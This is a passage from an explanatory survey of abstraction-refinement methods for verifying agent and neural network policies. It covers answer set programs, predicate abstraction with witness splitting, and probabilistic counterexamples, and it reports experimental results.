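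2. If the extended program has an answer set, the abstract one is genuine, and the search is over.
3. Otherwise, let the solver break the program's rules. It can switch off a rule or a constraint for particular constants, or make a fact true without a rule to justify it. Find a solution with as few violations as possible.
4. See which merged constants appear in the violations, and separate them.

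Saribatur and colleagues prove that if the abstract answer set is spurious, the solution in step 3 contains at least one violation. Their proof covers programs in which no rule applies "not" to a fact that belongs to a circular chain of rules. If the violations involve only constants that are already separate, the method tries another abstract answer set.

The choice of abstract answer set can make a large difference. One example has five items, each of type c or type d. Items 1 and 3 are marked, and an item of type c must get a label if some *other* item is marked. Since two items are marked, every item of type c gets a label.

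Merging all five items removes the information about which items are different, so the label becomes optional. In one spurious answer set, all the items are of type c and none has a label. To reproduce it, the solver must switch off the labelling rule for all five items, so the method separates all five and returns to the original problem. In another, there are items of both types and none has a label. The solver can reproduce this one with a single violation by making item 1 the only item of type c. The method then separates item 1 and keeps the other four together.

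### How hard the check can be

Saribatur and colleagues also worked out the complexity of the main questions. The last column applies when the number of arguments a fact can have is bounded by a constant:

| Question | In general | With a bounded number of arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Is this abstract answer set genuine? | NEXP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is it spurious? | coNEXP-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
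| Does the abstraction have any spurious answer set? | NEXP^NP-complete | Σ₃ᵖ-complete |

NEXP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can guess and verify in exponential time. Verification can take this long because one abstract fact may stand for exponentially many concrete facts. Σ₂ᵖ is the class of problems whose solutions a computer could guess and verify in polynomial time if it could also get instant answers to NP problems. Facts about a robot on a grid have only a few arguments, so the last column applies to the missing-person search.

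In both columns, deciding whether an abstract answer set is genuine is as hard as deciding whether the original program has any answer set. In the worst case, then, checking one candidate is no easier than the search that abstraction was meant to replace. Saribatur and Eiter saw a faster check in their tests, but this is not guaranteed in general.

### Experiments with DASPAR

Saribatur and colleagues built two prototypes. One, DASPAR, merges constants of one kind, such as the nodes of a graph. They tested it on the task of colouring 100 random ten-node graphs with three colours so that no neighbouring nodes shared a colour. Starting with all the nodes merged, the program ended with an average of 7.6 to 8.8 abstract nodes, depending on the settings, so merging reduced the number of nodes only a little. When only the colours of three particular nodes mattered, the averages fell to between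 4.4 and 7.5.

They also tested it on scheduling five tasks, with two ways of choosing a refinement. The first tries every way to split one group of time points and keeps the split that leads to the fewest violations. The second gives each time point that appears in a violation its own group. These are the averages when each decision took several abstract answer sets into account:

| Time points | Groups at the end, trying every split | Solver calls | Groups at the end, using the violations | Solver calls |
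|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.0 | 97 | 8.4 | 10 |
| 20 | 13.0 | 402 | 13.8 | 15 |
| 30 | 21.6 | 946 | 18.7 | 21 |

Using the violations directly required far fewer solver calls. With 30 time points, it also produced a coarser model, though that model kept 62% of the original number of time points.

The other prototype, mDASPAR, is for grids. It starts with large square regions and refines a region by cutting it into four smaller squares. Merging rows and columns separately would not allow this, because dividing a row in one corner would divide it across the whole grid.

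Saribatur and colleagues measured how detailed each final model was, using a measure that is 0 for an 8 × 8 grid divided into four quadrants and 0.89 for the same grid divided into 64 separate cells. On the task of explaining why a robot could not reach some cells, mDASPAR's models averaged 0.23, close to the 0.21 of the coarsest models known to work. On a planning task where the robot had to visit every cell, they averaged 0.71, although models with 0.36 would have been enough. In one version of the planning test, 16 runs failed because they exceeded a 500 MB memory limit.

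In a small user study, ten doctoral students marked the part of the grid that explained why a task was impossible. For unreachable cells, most of mDASPAR's models focused on similar areas. This may help someone who wants to know why a policy fails.

### Testing policies in mazes

In an appendix to the 2021 paper, Saribatur and colleagues return to agent policies. They generated 20 mazes and checked two policies in each. One follows the wall on the robot's right. The other, a naive policy, takes the first available direction in the order right, down, left, up. The program checked each counterexample one time step at a time, so that it could repair the first step that departed from the policy.

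| Policy | Mazes where it fails | Mazes where it works | Average refinements | Average detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| naive | 16 | 4 | 7.2 | 0.39 |
| right-hand | 6 | 14 | 12.5 | 0.63 |

The right-hand rule needed a more detailed model because it takes the robot through more of the maze. None of the final models had spurious answer sets, so they represented the policy's behaviour correctly.

Finding the failures in these tests did not require abstraction, because each policy produces only one run in a known maze with a known starting point, and we could simulate that run. The experiment shows that the program can pick out the parts of a maze that decide the outcome, but not that it finds failures faster.

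Saribatur and colleagues also checked the policies against all mazes at once, as the missing-person problem requires, by letting the solver choose the maze and the goal as well as the run. After a few refinements, mDASPAR found a failure of the naive policy in which the robot enters a dead end that it can leave only by moving left. After it moves left, the way to the right is free again, so it goes back in, and this repeats forever.

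For the right-hand rule, mDASPAR had to restore the whole original grid before it found a maze where the policy fails. The optional rules and the free choice of maze together produced many spurious runs, some of which led the program to refine irrelevant parts of the grid. A single coarse model may also not suit every maze, because the cells that trap the robot differ between mazes. A model that proves a failure in one maze can still allow spurious runs in another.

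Saribatur and colleagues say the check appears to be a bottleneck, because the solver has to ground the original program to carry it out. They suggest trying solvers that ground rules only when needed. A year later, *Abstraction for Non-Ground Answer Set Programs (Extended Abstract)* (Saribatur, Eiter and Schüller, 2022) still listed scalability, better refinement and the question of what makes an abstraction good as topics for future research. It summarises the colouring, scheduling and grid experiments, but not the tests of policies.

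## What changes when the policy is a neural network?

A neural network policy computes a score for each action from the values of the state variables and picks the action with the highest score. It has no short rules for a program to simplify, so to abstract it, a program has to find out which actions the network picks across all the concrete states in an abstract state, and there may be millions of them. *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) showed how to do this with a constraint solver. *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) added a refinement loop.

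### Keeping only what the network selects

Predicate abstraction merges concrete states that agree on every predicate in a chosen set. Here the predicates are linear constraints on integer variables, such as x = 7 or x ≤ y. The transitions follow existential abstraction.

Policy predicate abstraction adds the condition that the policy must choose the action, as Saribatur and Eiter's abstract system does. Write π(s) for the action the network picks in state s. There is a transition from abstract state A to abstract state B with action a if

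*there are a state s in A and a state t in B such that a can lead from s to t, and π(s) = a.*

The result is still an over-approximation, so it can prove a policy safe.

Each action has one or more operators, and each operator has a guard (its precondition) and an update that sets new values for the variables. If two operators of the same action apply in the same state, the outcome is uncertain. For example, moving a block may succeed or fail. The network selects the action but not the outcome, so the abstract model includes both outcomes.

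The extra condition makes each transition harder to compute, but it also removes many transitions, so fewer abstract states are reachable. In several of the 2022 tests with many predicates, checking the policy took less time than building an abstraction that ignored it.

### One copy of the network per query

To decide whether an abstract transition exists, the program queries an SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories"), which looks for numbers that satisfy a logical formula. In an example from Vinzent and colleagues, x and y range from 0 to 5, and the only predicate is x ≥ y. An operator with the guard x ≥ y lowers x by 1. Can it lead from "x ≥ y" to "x < y"? Writing x′ for the new value of x, the solver needs values for which

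*x ≥ y, x′ = x − 1 and x′ < y.*

The values x = 1 and y = 1 work, so ordinary predicate abstraction has this transition.

For policy predicate abstraction, the formula must also describe the network. It has a variable for each neuron's output and constraints that link these variables through the network's weights. If the network has three outputs and n₂ is the score of the transition's action, the formula also requires n₂ > n₁ and n₂ > n₃. The transition exists only if some state satisfies all these constraints.

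The hidden neurons make the query hard to solve. Each one computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(z, 0), so the solver may have to consider z ≤ 0 and z > 0 separately. Two hidden layers of 64 neurons each give up to 2¹²⁸ combinations, although a good solver can rule out many of them at once.

Bounded model checking needs even larger formulas. It searches for a failure run with a given number of steps by describing the whole run in one formula, and increases the number of steps if there is none. Because the network makes a decision at every step, the formula contains one copy of the network per step. A ten-step run with the network above involves 1,280 hidden neurons, whereas a query about one abstract transition always involves 128. If bounded model checking finds no failure, this shows only that the policy is safe up to the length checked.

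In the 2022 tests, bounded model checking quickly found some failures of one to three steps, but it could not check long runs. With six blocks, it reached only four to six steps in 12 hours, depending on the size of the network. On a sliding-tile puzzle with 64 neurons per layer, it did not finish checking one-step runs.

Policy predicate abstraction needs many more queries, so each must be fast. The program first lets the state variables take fractional values so that it can use Marabou, a solver designed for neural networks. If Marabou finds no solution, the transition does not exist. If it finds a solution in whole numbers, the transition exists. If the solution contains a fraction, such as x = 2.5, the program tries again with x ≤ 2 and, separately, with x ≥ 3, and continues this way until it has a definite answer. When the program used only a general-purpose solver, it almost never succeeded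 in building the abstract model.

The number of predicates also affects how long the analysis takes. If there are too few, each abstract state covers a large range of network inputs and the queries are slow, while too many predicates produce too many abstract states. An intermediate number worked best, but in 2022 people still had to choose the predicates by hand.

### When the network picks another action

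In this example, a drone is at height x in wind of strength y, where both range from 0 to 9. It starts on a platform at height 1, 2 or 3, with y = 5. It must first launch, which raises it by 1. Then it can hover or dive. Diving takes it to height 0, where it crashes. Once the drone is in the air, the network gives "dive" a score of x + y and "hover" a score of 8, so the drone dives if x + y is at least 9.

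Suppose the abstract model does not yet distinguish between heights above 0, and the search returns the counterexample "launch, dive". If we ignore the network, a drone that starts at height 1 can launch to (x = 2, y = 5) and then dive. But the network gives "dive" a score of 7 there, so the real drone hovers. The abstract model includes the dive because of a witness such as (x = 4, y = 5), where the score is 9.

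Vinzent and colleagues call it policy-induced spuriousness when the transition exists in the reached state but the network chooses another action. The rule-based robot had the same problem when its policy selected no matching plan. Saribatur and Eiter could read that policy and restore the missing instruction, but a network's weights contain no such instruction.

Cartesian refinement cannot repair this directly, because it works only if the states from which the plan could have continued form a Cartesian set. The states in which the drone dives include (9, 0) and (0, 9), and any Cartesian set that contains both also contains (0, 0), where the drone hovers. A single cut also cannot separate (2, 5) from all the states in which the drone dives, since these include (2, 7), which has the same height, and (4, 5), which has the same wind. However, any two different states differ in at least one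 variable, so the program can always separate the reached state from one witness.

### Two ways to separate the states

The repair called witness splitting does exactly this. For each variable v, let s(v) be its value in the reached state and w(v) its value in the witness. The program adds

*v < w(v) if s(v) < w(v), and v > w(v) if s(v) > w(v).*

For the drone, the reached state is (2, 5) and the witness is (4, 5). They have the same y, so the program adds only the predicate x < 4.

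The alternative, concretization exclusion, ignores the witness and separates the reached state from every other state. For each variable v, it adds

*v ≤ s(v) − 1 and v ≥ s(v) + 1.*

For the drone, this gives x ≤ 1, x ≥ 3, y ≤ 4 and y ≥ 6. Only (2, 5) makes all four false. (The drone also needs a variable for whether it has launched, but we can assume the abstraction already keeps this exact.)

Neither repair produces the network's actual rule, x + y ≥ 9. That rule would be a valid predicate and would immediately separate the states where the drone dives from those where it hovers. But the boundary between two actions is usually much more complicated in a network with hidden layers, and Vinzent and colleagues left describing it to future work.

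### Carrying a repair back to the start

In the drone example, adding the predicate x < 4 alone might not be enough. The abstract start state still contains all three platform heights, and launching from it can lead to states with x < 4 and to states with x ≥ 4. The search can return "launch, dive" again, and the check can again try a start at height 1. The program also needs a predicate that distinguishes the start heights.

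It finds one by computing a weakest precondition, which is the condition that must hold before an update for a given condition to hold afterwards. The program computes it by replacing each variable in the given condition with the expression the update assigns to that variable. Launching sets x to x + 1, so the weakest precondition of x < 4 is x + 1 < 4, or x < 3. The program also adds x < 3, which separates a start at height 3 from the other two.

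The whole refinement step takes the abstract start state and the operators of the counterexample, and works as follows:

1. Ignore the network. For each operator in turn, ask a solver whether some real start state can follow the earlier operators and then satisfy this operator's guard. After the last operator, ask whether the run can end in an unsafe state.
2. If the answer is ever no, let φ be the guard or unsafe condition that the run could not satisfy, and go to step 5.
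3. Otherwise, take one concrete run that the solver found and evaluate the network in each of its states. If the network always picks the required action, report that the policy is unsafe and stop.
4. If not, go to the first state where it picks another action, and let φ be the condition from witness splitting or concretization exclusion.
5. Add φ as a predicate, along with its weakest precondition at every earlier step of the run.

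The program then searches the refined model. It starts with no predicates, so the early rounds mostly add guards and parts of the unsafe condition. In practice, it splits each φ into its individual constraints, because the abstraction code accepts only simple predicates. Together, these constraints can still be used to separate any states that φ separates.

Unlike Clarke's path check, this check does not require the concrete run to pass through the same abstract states as the counterexample. One repair can therefore deal with several abstract runs that use the same operators.

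### Why checking one run is enough

Step 3 tests only one concrete run, so it can reject a counterexample that is genuine from a different start state. The drone's "launch, dive" is an example. From height 3, the drone launches to (4, 5), where the network does dive, and the drone crashes. To test every start state at once, the program would need a query with one copy of the network for each step, as in bounded model checking.

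The loop will still find the crash. Once it has the predicate x < 3, any counterexample that starts with x ≥ 3 must start at height 3, so the check must try that height. Concretization exclusion may take longer. Its weakest preconditions separate height 1 from heights 2 and 3 but don't separate 2 from 3, so the program may have to reject a start at height 2 first.

Vinzent and colleagues prove that the loop always ends with a correct answer if it has enough time and memory. It ends because every refinement splits at least one abstract state, as in Clarke's loop.

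This follows from the witnesses of the abstract transitions up to the point where the run breaks. Each witness leads to a concrete state in the same abstract state as the next witness, but the two concrete states may differ. If the new predicates separate any such pair, the refinement has made progress. Otherwise, each weakest precondition has the same truth value at its witness as φ has at the last one. But φ has the opposite truth value in the state that the concrete run reached. A new predicate must therefore separate the first witness from the start of the concrete run, which previously shared an abstract state.

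### The 2023 experiment

Vinzent and colleagues tested the loop on 27 policies for three kinds of task:

- **Blocksworld:** The policy stacks four, six or eight blocks, and too many blocks on the table is unsafe. Moves can fail.
- **8-puzzle:** The policy slides tiles on a 3 × 3 board, and certain tile positions are unsafe. Moves can fail here too.
- **Transport:** A truck carries packages over a bridge with limited capacity, and crossing with too heavy a load is unsafe.

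Every policy was a small network with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons each. For Blocksworld and the 8-puzzle, some networks took the cost of moves into account ("cost-aware") and others did not. Every run had a limit of 12 hours and 4 GB of memory.

Witness splitting proved 14 policies safe and 6 unsafe, and left 7 undecided. Concretization exclusion decided three fewer policies but was faster on 11, mostly easier ones, where adding many predicates at once did little harm.

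For comparison, the researchers translated the networks into constraints for nuXmv, a general-purpose model checker, and ran six of its methods. These included bounded model checking and nuXmv's own version of predicate abstraction with CEGAR. The table gives some of the times in seconds, and a dash means that the method did not finish:

| Task and neurons per layer | Result | Witness splitting | Without heuristic search | Concretization exclusion | Fastest nuXmv method |
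|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks, 16 | safe | 8.6 | 12.6 | 4.1 | – |
| 6 blocks, 64 | safe | 5,934 | – | 1,148 | – |
| 6 blocks, cost-aware, 16 | safe | 2,413 | – | 27,314 | – |
| 8-puzzle, 64 | safe | 42,286 | – | – | – |
| 8 blocks, cost-aware, 16 | unsafe | 169 | 28,757 | 10 | 7.8 |
| 8-puzzle, cost-aware, 16 | unsafe | 8,039 | – | 7,383 | 811 |
| Transport, 16 | unsafe | 1.3 | 1.2 | 335 | 246 |

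None of the nuXmv methods proved any policy safe, although all except bounded model checking could in principle have done so. nuXmv's predicate abstraction with CEGAR did not finish on any policy. This suggests that treating the network as just another complicated guard is impractical, and that the special solver and repairs are necessary.

On three of the six unsafe policies, the fastest nuXmv method found a failure 10 to 22 times as fast as witness splitting. On the other three, all in Transport, witness splitting was at least 11 times as fast as the fastest nuXmv method. All six failures took only one to four steps, which suits bounded model checking.

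Heuristic search was the most important improvement. In each round, the program stops at the first abstract failure instead of building the whole abstract model. To find a failure quickly, it first explores the abstract states that disagree with the unsafe condition on the fewest predicates. This guide is crude; for the drone, it favours low heights because a crash means height 0, even though the drone dives only if it reaches height 4. Heuristic search still let the program decide seven more policies, and it cut one run with eight blocks from about eight hours to under three minutes.

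The program also saves time by reusing earlier answers. If the coarser model had no transition between two abstract states, there can be none between their parts. If an old witness and the state it leads to lie in the two parts being checked, the transition still exists. This usually saved only a little time.

The loop generally struggled beyond about 80 predicates, although it proved two 8-puzzle policies safe with 123 and 128. Slow queries can stop it much earlier. With eight blocks and a cost-aware network of 64 neurons per layer, it ran out of time after completing only four rounds and adding 21 predicates.

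Most refinements dealt with ordinary spuriousness rather than the network's choices. On the 8-puzzle policy with 123 predicates, only 14 of 72 rounds repaired a policy-induced failure, but in one Transport experiment, 20 of 22 did. Vinzent and colleagues suspect that the program was trying one start state after another until it found the right one, which can happen because it checks only one run per round.

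### Looking for better predicates

Witness splitting adds a predicate for every variable in which the reached state and the witness differ, even if the network's decision depends on only one of them. Vinzent, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification*, tried to identify the variables that affect the decision.

Their program starts from the witness and moves some variables partway towards their values in the reached state. If the solver proves that the network still picks the same action for every such change, those variables are irrelevant at that distance. The program adds variables to the irrelevant group one at a time, starting with those that seem to affect the network's scores least. It repeats this at different distances to find the shortest distance at which some variable becomes relevant, and then splits only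 on the relevant variables.

They compared seven versions on 18 of the earlier policies, with ten random seeds each. At least one version decided 16 of the policies. The versions with this selection were fastest on 7 of those, and the versions that split on all variables on 5. Choosing only the variable with the largest effect on the scores was fastest on 3, and choosing variables and split points at random on 1. On 9 policies, every version, including the random one, averaged a time of the same order of magnitude as the best.

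The selection reduced the number of predicates that each repair added, but the program then needed more rounds. On one six-block task, policy repairs added an average of 17 predicates instead of 30, while the average number of rounds rose from 20 to 31. The final total hardly changed, at 45 predicates instead of 48, because other repairs added most of the saved predicates back. Splitting right at the witness usually worked better than splitting halfway between the two states.

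### Safe because it is stuck

The networks in these experiments could pick an action that was impossible in the current state. This ended the run, so a policy could pass the check by getting stuck before it reached an unsafe state.

The usual remedy is applicability filtering, which makes the policy choose the highest-scoring action among those that are possible. Vinzent and Hoffmann (2024), in *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification*, added this to the method. Without filtering, a query about action a only has to require that a scores higher than every other action. With filtering, it must require for every other action b that

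*score(a) > score(b), or b is impossible in s.*

An action is impossible only if the guards of all its operators fail. Suppose action b has 10 operators and each guard has 3 conditions. Listing every way for all the guards to fail, with one failed condition per operator, gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. Vinzent and Hoffmann instead require, for each operator separately, that either action a scores higher than action b or the operator's guard fails. This is equivalent but takes only 10 requirements with 4 alternatives each. Their program also removes alternatives that the abstract state rules out.

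On a four-block task, these and similar changes cut the time from 41,459 seconds to 40, close to the 27 seconds the check took without filtering. Larger tasks were still much slower with filtering. Checking one six-block policy took 98 seconds without it and 22,756 seconds with it. Overall, the program proved 8 of the 27 policies safe and 10 unsafe, and left 9 undecided.

Filtering also showed that two 8-puzzle policies, which the 2023 experiment had proved safe, were unsafe when they could choose only possible actions. The earlier proofs were correct for the policies without filtering, but they would have misled anyone who planned to use the networks with a filter.

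### Policies that are easier to check

Some of the policies in these benchmarks were also useless. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, 2024) reports that the neural policies for the 8-puzzle and the original Transport task never reach their goal. Five of the six failures found in 2023 were in these policies, so the experiment gives little evidence of how well the loop finds failures in policies that mostly work.

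Jain and colleagues also replaced the networks with tree ensembles, which add up the scores from many decision trees. Each branch compares one variable with a number, so each leaf covers a Cartesian set of inputs. The abstraction and refinement stay the same, but a solver for tree ensembles answers the queries. They trained the trees to imitate neural policies, and the trees usually performed about as well. Verification was faster in almost every case, often by orders of magnitude. For several policies, the program proved the tree version safe, sometimes within seconds, but could not verify the original network in 12 hours.

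The method was also applied for the first time to a state space with real-valued variables, to check policies that steer a small robot around obstacles. For one safe neural policy, the check took about the same time regardless of how many steps away the nearest obstacle was. But the model of the robot's sensors was itself an over-approximation, so a failure it finds might exist only in the model.

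Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning*, tested networks whose hidden neurons compute "and" or "or" over yes-or-no inputs. These formula networks also learned by imitating ordinary neural policies. With 24 hours and 16 GB of memory per run, the program could decide only 5 of 26 ordinary neural policies. It decided 12 formula networks trained to copy the original network's choices and 16 trained to copy its scores, but those trained to copy scores were often much worse at reaching the goal. In the most extreme case, the running time fell from 22,528 seconds to 43.

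This comparison favours the formula networks somewhat, because Putrich and colleagues trained several for each task and reported the one with the best verification result. They also found unsafe runs by sampling for 18 of the 21 ordinary policies on which the check had timed out. These failures were easy to find without abstraction, but the loop had not found them in a day.

All of this work treats an uncertain outcome as possible, however unlikely it is. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extends the method to outcomes with known probabilities.

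## What counts as a counterexample when outcomes are random?

If a policy must never reach an unsafe state, a single run that reaches one is a counterexample. But when moves can go wrong at random, even a good policy usually has some run that ends badly. A more practical requirement limits the probability of failure, such as "the robot falls into a hole with probability at most 0.3". One run that ends in a hole is not enough to show that the policy violates this limit, because that run may be very unlikely.

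### A start state, an adversary and a set of paths

Each operator now has one or more possible outcomes with known probabilities. Some choices may still have no probability attached, for example when two operators of the action the policy picked apply in the same state. An adversary is a function that settles these open choices by picking one operator in each state. Once we fix a start state s and an adversary A, only chance remains, and the probability of reaching an unsafe state is a definite number, Pr(A, s). The policy is safe for the bound p if

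*for every start state s and every adversary A, Pr(A, s) ≤ p.*

A counterexample is a start state and an adversary for which Pr(A, s) is greater than p.

The evidence for a counterexample is a set of paths, each of which stops at its first unsafe state. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its outcomes, and the probability of the set is the sum over its paths. If the total probability of all such paths exceeds p, then some finite subset of them also has a total probability above p.

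That number can be large. Chadha and Viswanathan (2008), in *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes*, show this with a small loop. Suppose a robot slips into a hole with probability 0.001 at each attempt and otherwise tries again. The n shortest paths into the hole have a total probability of

*1 − 0.999ⁿ,*

so it takes 693 paths to exceed a bound of 0.5. If the requirement is that the probability must be strictly less than 1, no finite set of paths can refute it, although the robot is certain to fall in eventually.

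Chadha and Viswanathan therefore use a small probabilistic model as the counterexample. In this case, the model is the loop. Finding the smallest such model is NP-complete, but a polynomial-time algorithm can find a counterexample that stops being one if we remove any state or transition. The methods below use sets of paths instead.

### Two paths that need different start states

Suppose a robot walks along a corridor with three lanes. There is one hole, in either the left or the right lane, so there are two concrete start states. The robot starts in the middle, and its policy is always to walk forward. On the first step it drifts left with probability 0.2, right with probability 0.2, and stays in the middle with probability 0.6. On the second step it walks straight ahead and falls if the hole is in its lane. The bound is 0.3.

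The real robot falls with probability 0.2, wherever the hole is. But suppose the abstract model tracks the robot's lane and ignores the hole's location. The abstract robot can then fall from either lane, because one concrete state has a hole on the left and another has a hole on the right. An abstract adversary can choose the fall in both lanes, which gives two paths with a total probability of 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4.

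Each path can really happen, so checking them one at a time would not expose the false alarm. In 2008, Hermanns, Wachter and Zhang, in *Probabilistic CEGAR*, showed how to check them together. Their program collects the paths of an abstract counterexample, starting with the most probable, and compares three numbers:

- P_all is the probability of reaching an unsafe state in the abstract counterexample.
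- P_set is the total probability of the paths collected so far.
- P_max is the largest total that these paths can have from a single concrete start state.

To find P_max, the program works out which start states allow each path. It then uses a MaxSMT solver, which looks for values that satisfy conditions with the greatest total weight. Here the weight of each condition is the probability of its path. There are three possible results:

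- If *P_max > p*, the counterexample is genuine.
- If *P_max + (P_all − P_set) ≤ p*, it is spurious, because even the paths not yet collected could not lift the total above the bound.
- Otherwise, the program needs more paths.

In the corridor, P_all and P_set are both 0.4, but P_max is only 0.2. Since 0.2 + 0 ≤ 0.3, the counterexample is spurious.

The program repairs this by splitting the initial states. The variable h is 1 when the hole is on the left and 2 when it is on the right, so the predicate h ≤ 1 separates the two layouts. The hole does not move, so the predicate also separates them after the first step. An abstract robot that starts with the hole on the left can no longer fall in the right lane. The highest abstract probability drops to 0.2, which proves that the policy meets the bound.

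If h could change during the run, the split might affect only the start. The search could then return the same two paths from one half, but one of them would now be impossible on its own, so an ordinary path repair could remove it.

### What the first version achieved

Hermanns and colleagues tested their program, PASS, on communication protocols and compared it with PRISM, a leading probabilistic model checker that builds the full model. On a wireless network protocol, raising one limit from 5 to 6 increased PRISM's time from 93 to 302 seconds and PASS's from 72 to 88. The extra states were not on the most probable paths, so refinement never had to distinguish them. On a harder version, PRISM did not finish within two hours, and PASS took 311 seconds.

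On a file-transfer protocol, PASS was slower for a property that depended on most of the model's details. For another property, it proved a bound for every file length above 16 within five seconds, although covering all those lengths made the model infinite. Newer work, such as *Structural Abstraction and Refinement for Probabilistic Programs* (2025), proposes other refinement methods for checking probability bounds on programs.

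### Four reasons for a false alarm

Vinzent and colleagues combined this check with their method for neural policies. A network can rule out a path that the transitions allow, and it can also prevent several paths from sharing a start state. There are therefore four reasons why an abstract counterexample may be spurious, which we can illustrate with variations on the corridor:

| What fails | Because of the transitions | Because of the policy |
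|---|---|---|
| a single path | No run can follow it. *The left lane never has a hole.* | A run could follow it, but the network picks another action. *The robot always jumps over the left hole.* |
| the set of paths | Each path can happen, but no single start state allows enough of them. *The hole is on the left or on the right.* | One start state would allow enough of them, but not with this network. *Both lanes have holes, and the network jumps over the left one in bright light and the right one in dim light.* |

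In the last case, a robot that never jumped would fall into one of the two holes with probability 0.4, in any light. With this network, the robot falls only into the right hole in bright light and only into the left hole in dim light, so its probability of falling is 0.2 from each start state. The program has to split the start states by light level.

### The algorithm for neural policies

The abstract model is much like the earlier one for neural policies, except that each transition leads to a set of outcomes with probabilities. A transition exists only if there is a single concrete state that can produce all its outcomes and in which the network picks the transition's action. Computing these transitions took only slightly longer than without probabilities, probably because each operator has few outcomes.

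The loop works as follows:

1. Start with only the unsafe condition as a predicate.
2. Find the abstract start state and adversary with the highest probability of reaching an unsafe state. If this probability is at most p, report that the policy is safe.
3. Otherwise, collect the paths of this counterexample, most probable first. Ignore the network for now, and ask a solver whether a concrete run can follow each path. If not, add predicates to remove the path and return to step 2.
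4. Once the collected paths might exceed p, compute P_max, still ignoring the network. If the set is spurious, split the start states and return to step 2. If the result is undecided, collect more paths.
5. If P_max is greater than p, keep only the paths that the best start state allows. Check whether the network permits each of them from some start state. If it does not, use witness splitting, as in the version without probabilities, and return to step 2.
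6. Check whether the network permits all these paths from the same start state. If so, report that the policy is unsafe. If not, split the start states and return to step 2.

The network comes last because queries that include it are the most expensive.

To split the start states, the program takes a concrete start state for each path that needs separating. For each variable v, it lists the distinct values in these states and adds the predicate "v ≤ value" for each one except the largest. If the start states (x, y) are (1, 5), (2, 5) and (4, 5), it adds x ≤ 1 and x ≤ 2. It adds nothing for y, which is always 5.

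### What the algorithm guarantees

A "safe" result is correct because the abstract model never underestimates the highest probability of failure. An "unsafe" result is correct because the program has found one start state from which enough of the paths can really happen.

However, step 6 can reject a genuine counterexample. Suppose the bound is 0.3 and the program has kept three paths with probabilities 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1. The network may allow the first two from one start state and the third only from another. The first two add up to 0.35, which exceeds the bound, but the program requires all three from the same start state, so it refines the model. An exact check would have to find the best subset of paths while also reasoning about the network, and few solvers can do this.

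This can delay the answer but does not affect its correctness. As in the version without probabilities, every refinement splits at least one abstract state, so the loop gives a correct answer if it has enough time and memory.

The program also has to avoid collecting paths forever in step 4. Once the paths' total abstract probability exceeds p, it stops when it reaches a path with probability below 1 in 100,000. If P_max is still too low, it then splits the start states. Since the paths' probabilities add up to at most 1, no more than 100,000 paths can be above the 1 in 100,000 limit.

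### From a yes-or-no answer to an interval

Often we don't have a particular bound in mind and want to know how likely the policy is to fail in the worst case. The program can find an interval for this probability by running the loop with different bounds. The upper end is the highest failure probability in the latest abstract model, and the lower end is the largest total probability that the program has confirmed with real paths.

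The default search starts with p = 0. It raises p in steps of 0.05 when it confirms a failure probability above p, and lowers p when the abstract model shows that p is safe. It keeps the predicates from earlier rounds and stops when the interval is at most 0.05 wide.

In the corridor with one hole, the first abstract model puts the upper end of the interval at 0.4. The first path is real, so the lower end rises to 0.2 and the program sets p to 0.2. It then collects the second path, finds that the two paths need different start states, and separates those states. The upper end drops to 0.2, the correct value, which closes the interval.

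If the program runs out of time, the interval is still valid, though it may be too wide to be useful.

### The 2026 experiment

Vinzent and colleagues tested the search on 32 task-policy pairs, with 12 hours and 4 GB of memory for each. They adapted the Blocksworld, 8-puzzle and Transport tasks so that bad outcomes happened at random. For example, a block may drop onto the table, or a truck with more than one package may drop one. Some policies used applicability filtering, which limited them to possible actions.

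The search finished on 16 of the 32. These are some of the results, where a dash means that it ran out of time or memory:

| Task and neurons per layer | Filtering | Failure probability | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks, 64 | no | 0.17 to 0.19 | 7,553 |
| 4 blocks, 32 | no | 0.25 to 0.27 | 33 |
| 4 blocks, 32 | yes | 0.19 to 1 | – |
| 4 blocks, cost-aware, 32 | yes | 0.17 to 0.44 | – |
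| 6 blocks, 32 | no | 0.27 to 0.30 | 14,227 |
| 8 blocks, 16 | no | 0.95 to 1 | 454 |
| Transport, 16 | no | 0.1 to 1 | – |

These probabilities are for the worst start state and the worst adversary, so a policy with an interval of 0.95 to 1 may fail much less often from a typical start.

Ten of the 16 finished searches did not prove a policy safe, because the interval was 0.95 to 1 or 0.99 to 1 and the program only had to confirm that the policy was very likely to fail. The program found an upper end below 1 in only nine of the 32 cases, eight with four blocks and one with six. Ten of the unfinished searches ended with an interval of 0.1 to 1, including all four for Transport.

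For 8 of the 32 policies, the program had to collect more than 10,000 paths, and six of these searches did not finish. The limit of 1 in 100,000 did not help, because the paths' total probability was still too low for the limit to apply. Filtering seems to make this worse, since six of the eight policies used it and their counterexamples tended to consist of many unlikely paths. As future work, the paper suggests more compact ways to represent sets of paths.

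Checking one fixed bound can be faster than finding an interval, especially if the bound is far from the real probability. For a four-block policy whose worst-case failure probability was between 0.27 and 0.28, the direct check proved a bound of 0.5 in 399 seconds, while the interval search took 1,145 seconds to prove the same bound. But with filtering, the direct check did not finish, and the interval search proved the bound in 2,056 seconds.

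The researchers also translated the policies into the input languages of five general probabilistic model checkers, including PRISM and Storm. Across all the configurations they tried, these tools solved only one of the 32 cases. Storm took 180 seconds on a six-block policy with 16 neurons per layer, while the new method took less than 80 seconds. A better translation might improve the tools' results, since they have no special support for neural networks and some had to round the neurons' values.

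### When the aim is to find a good policy

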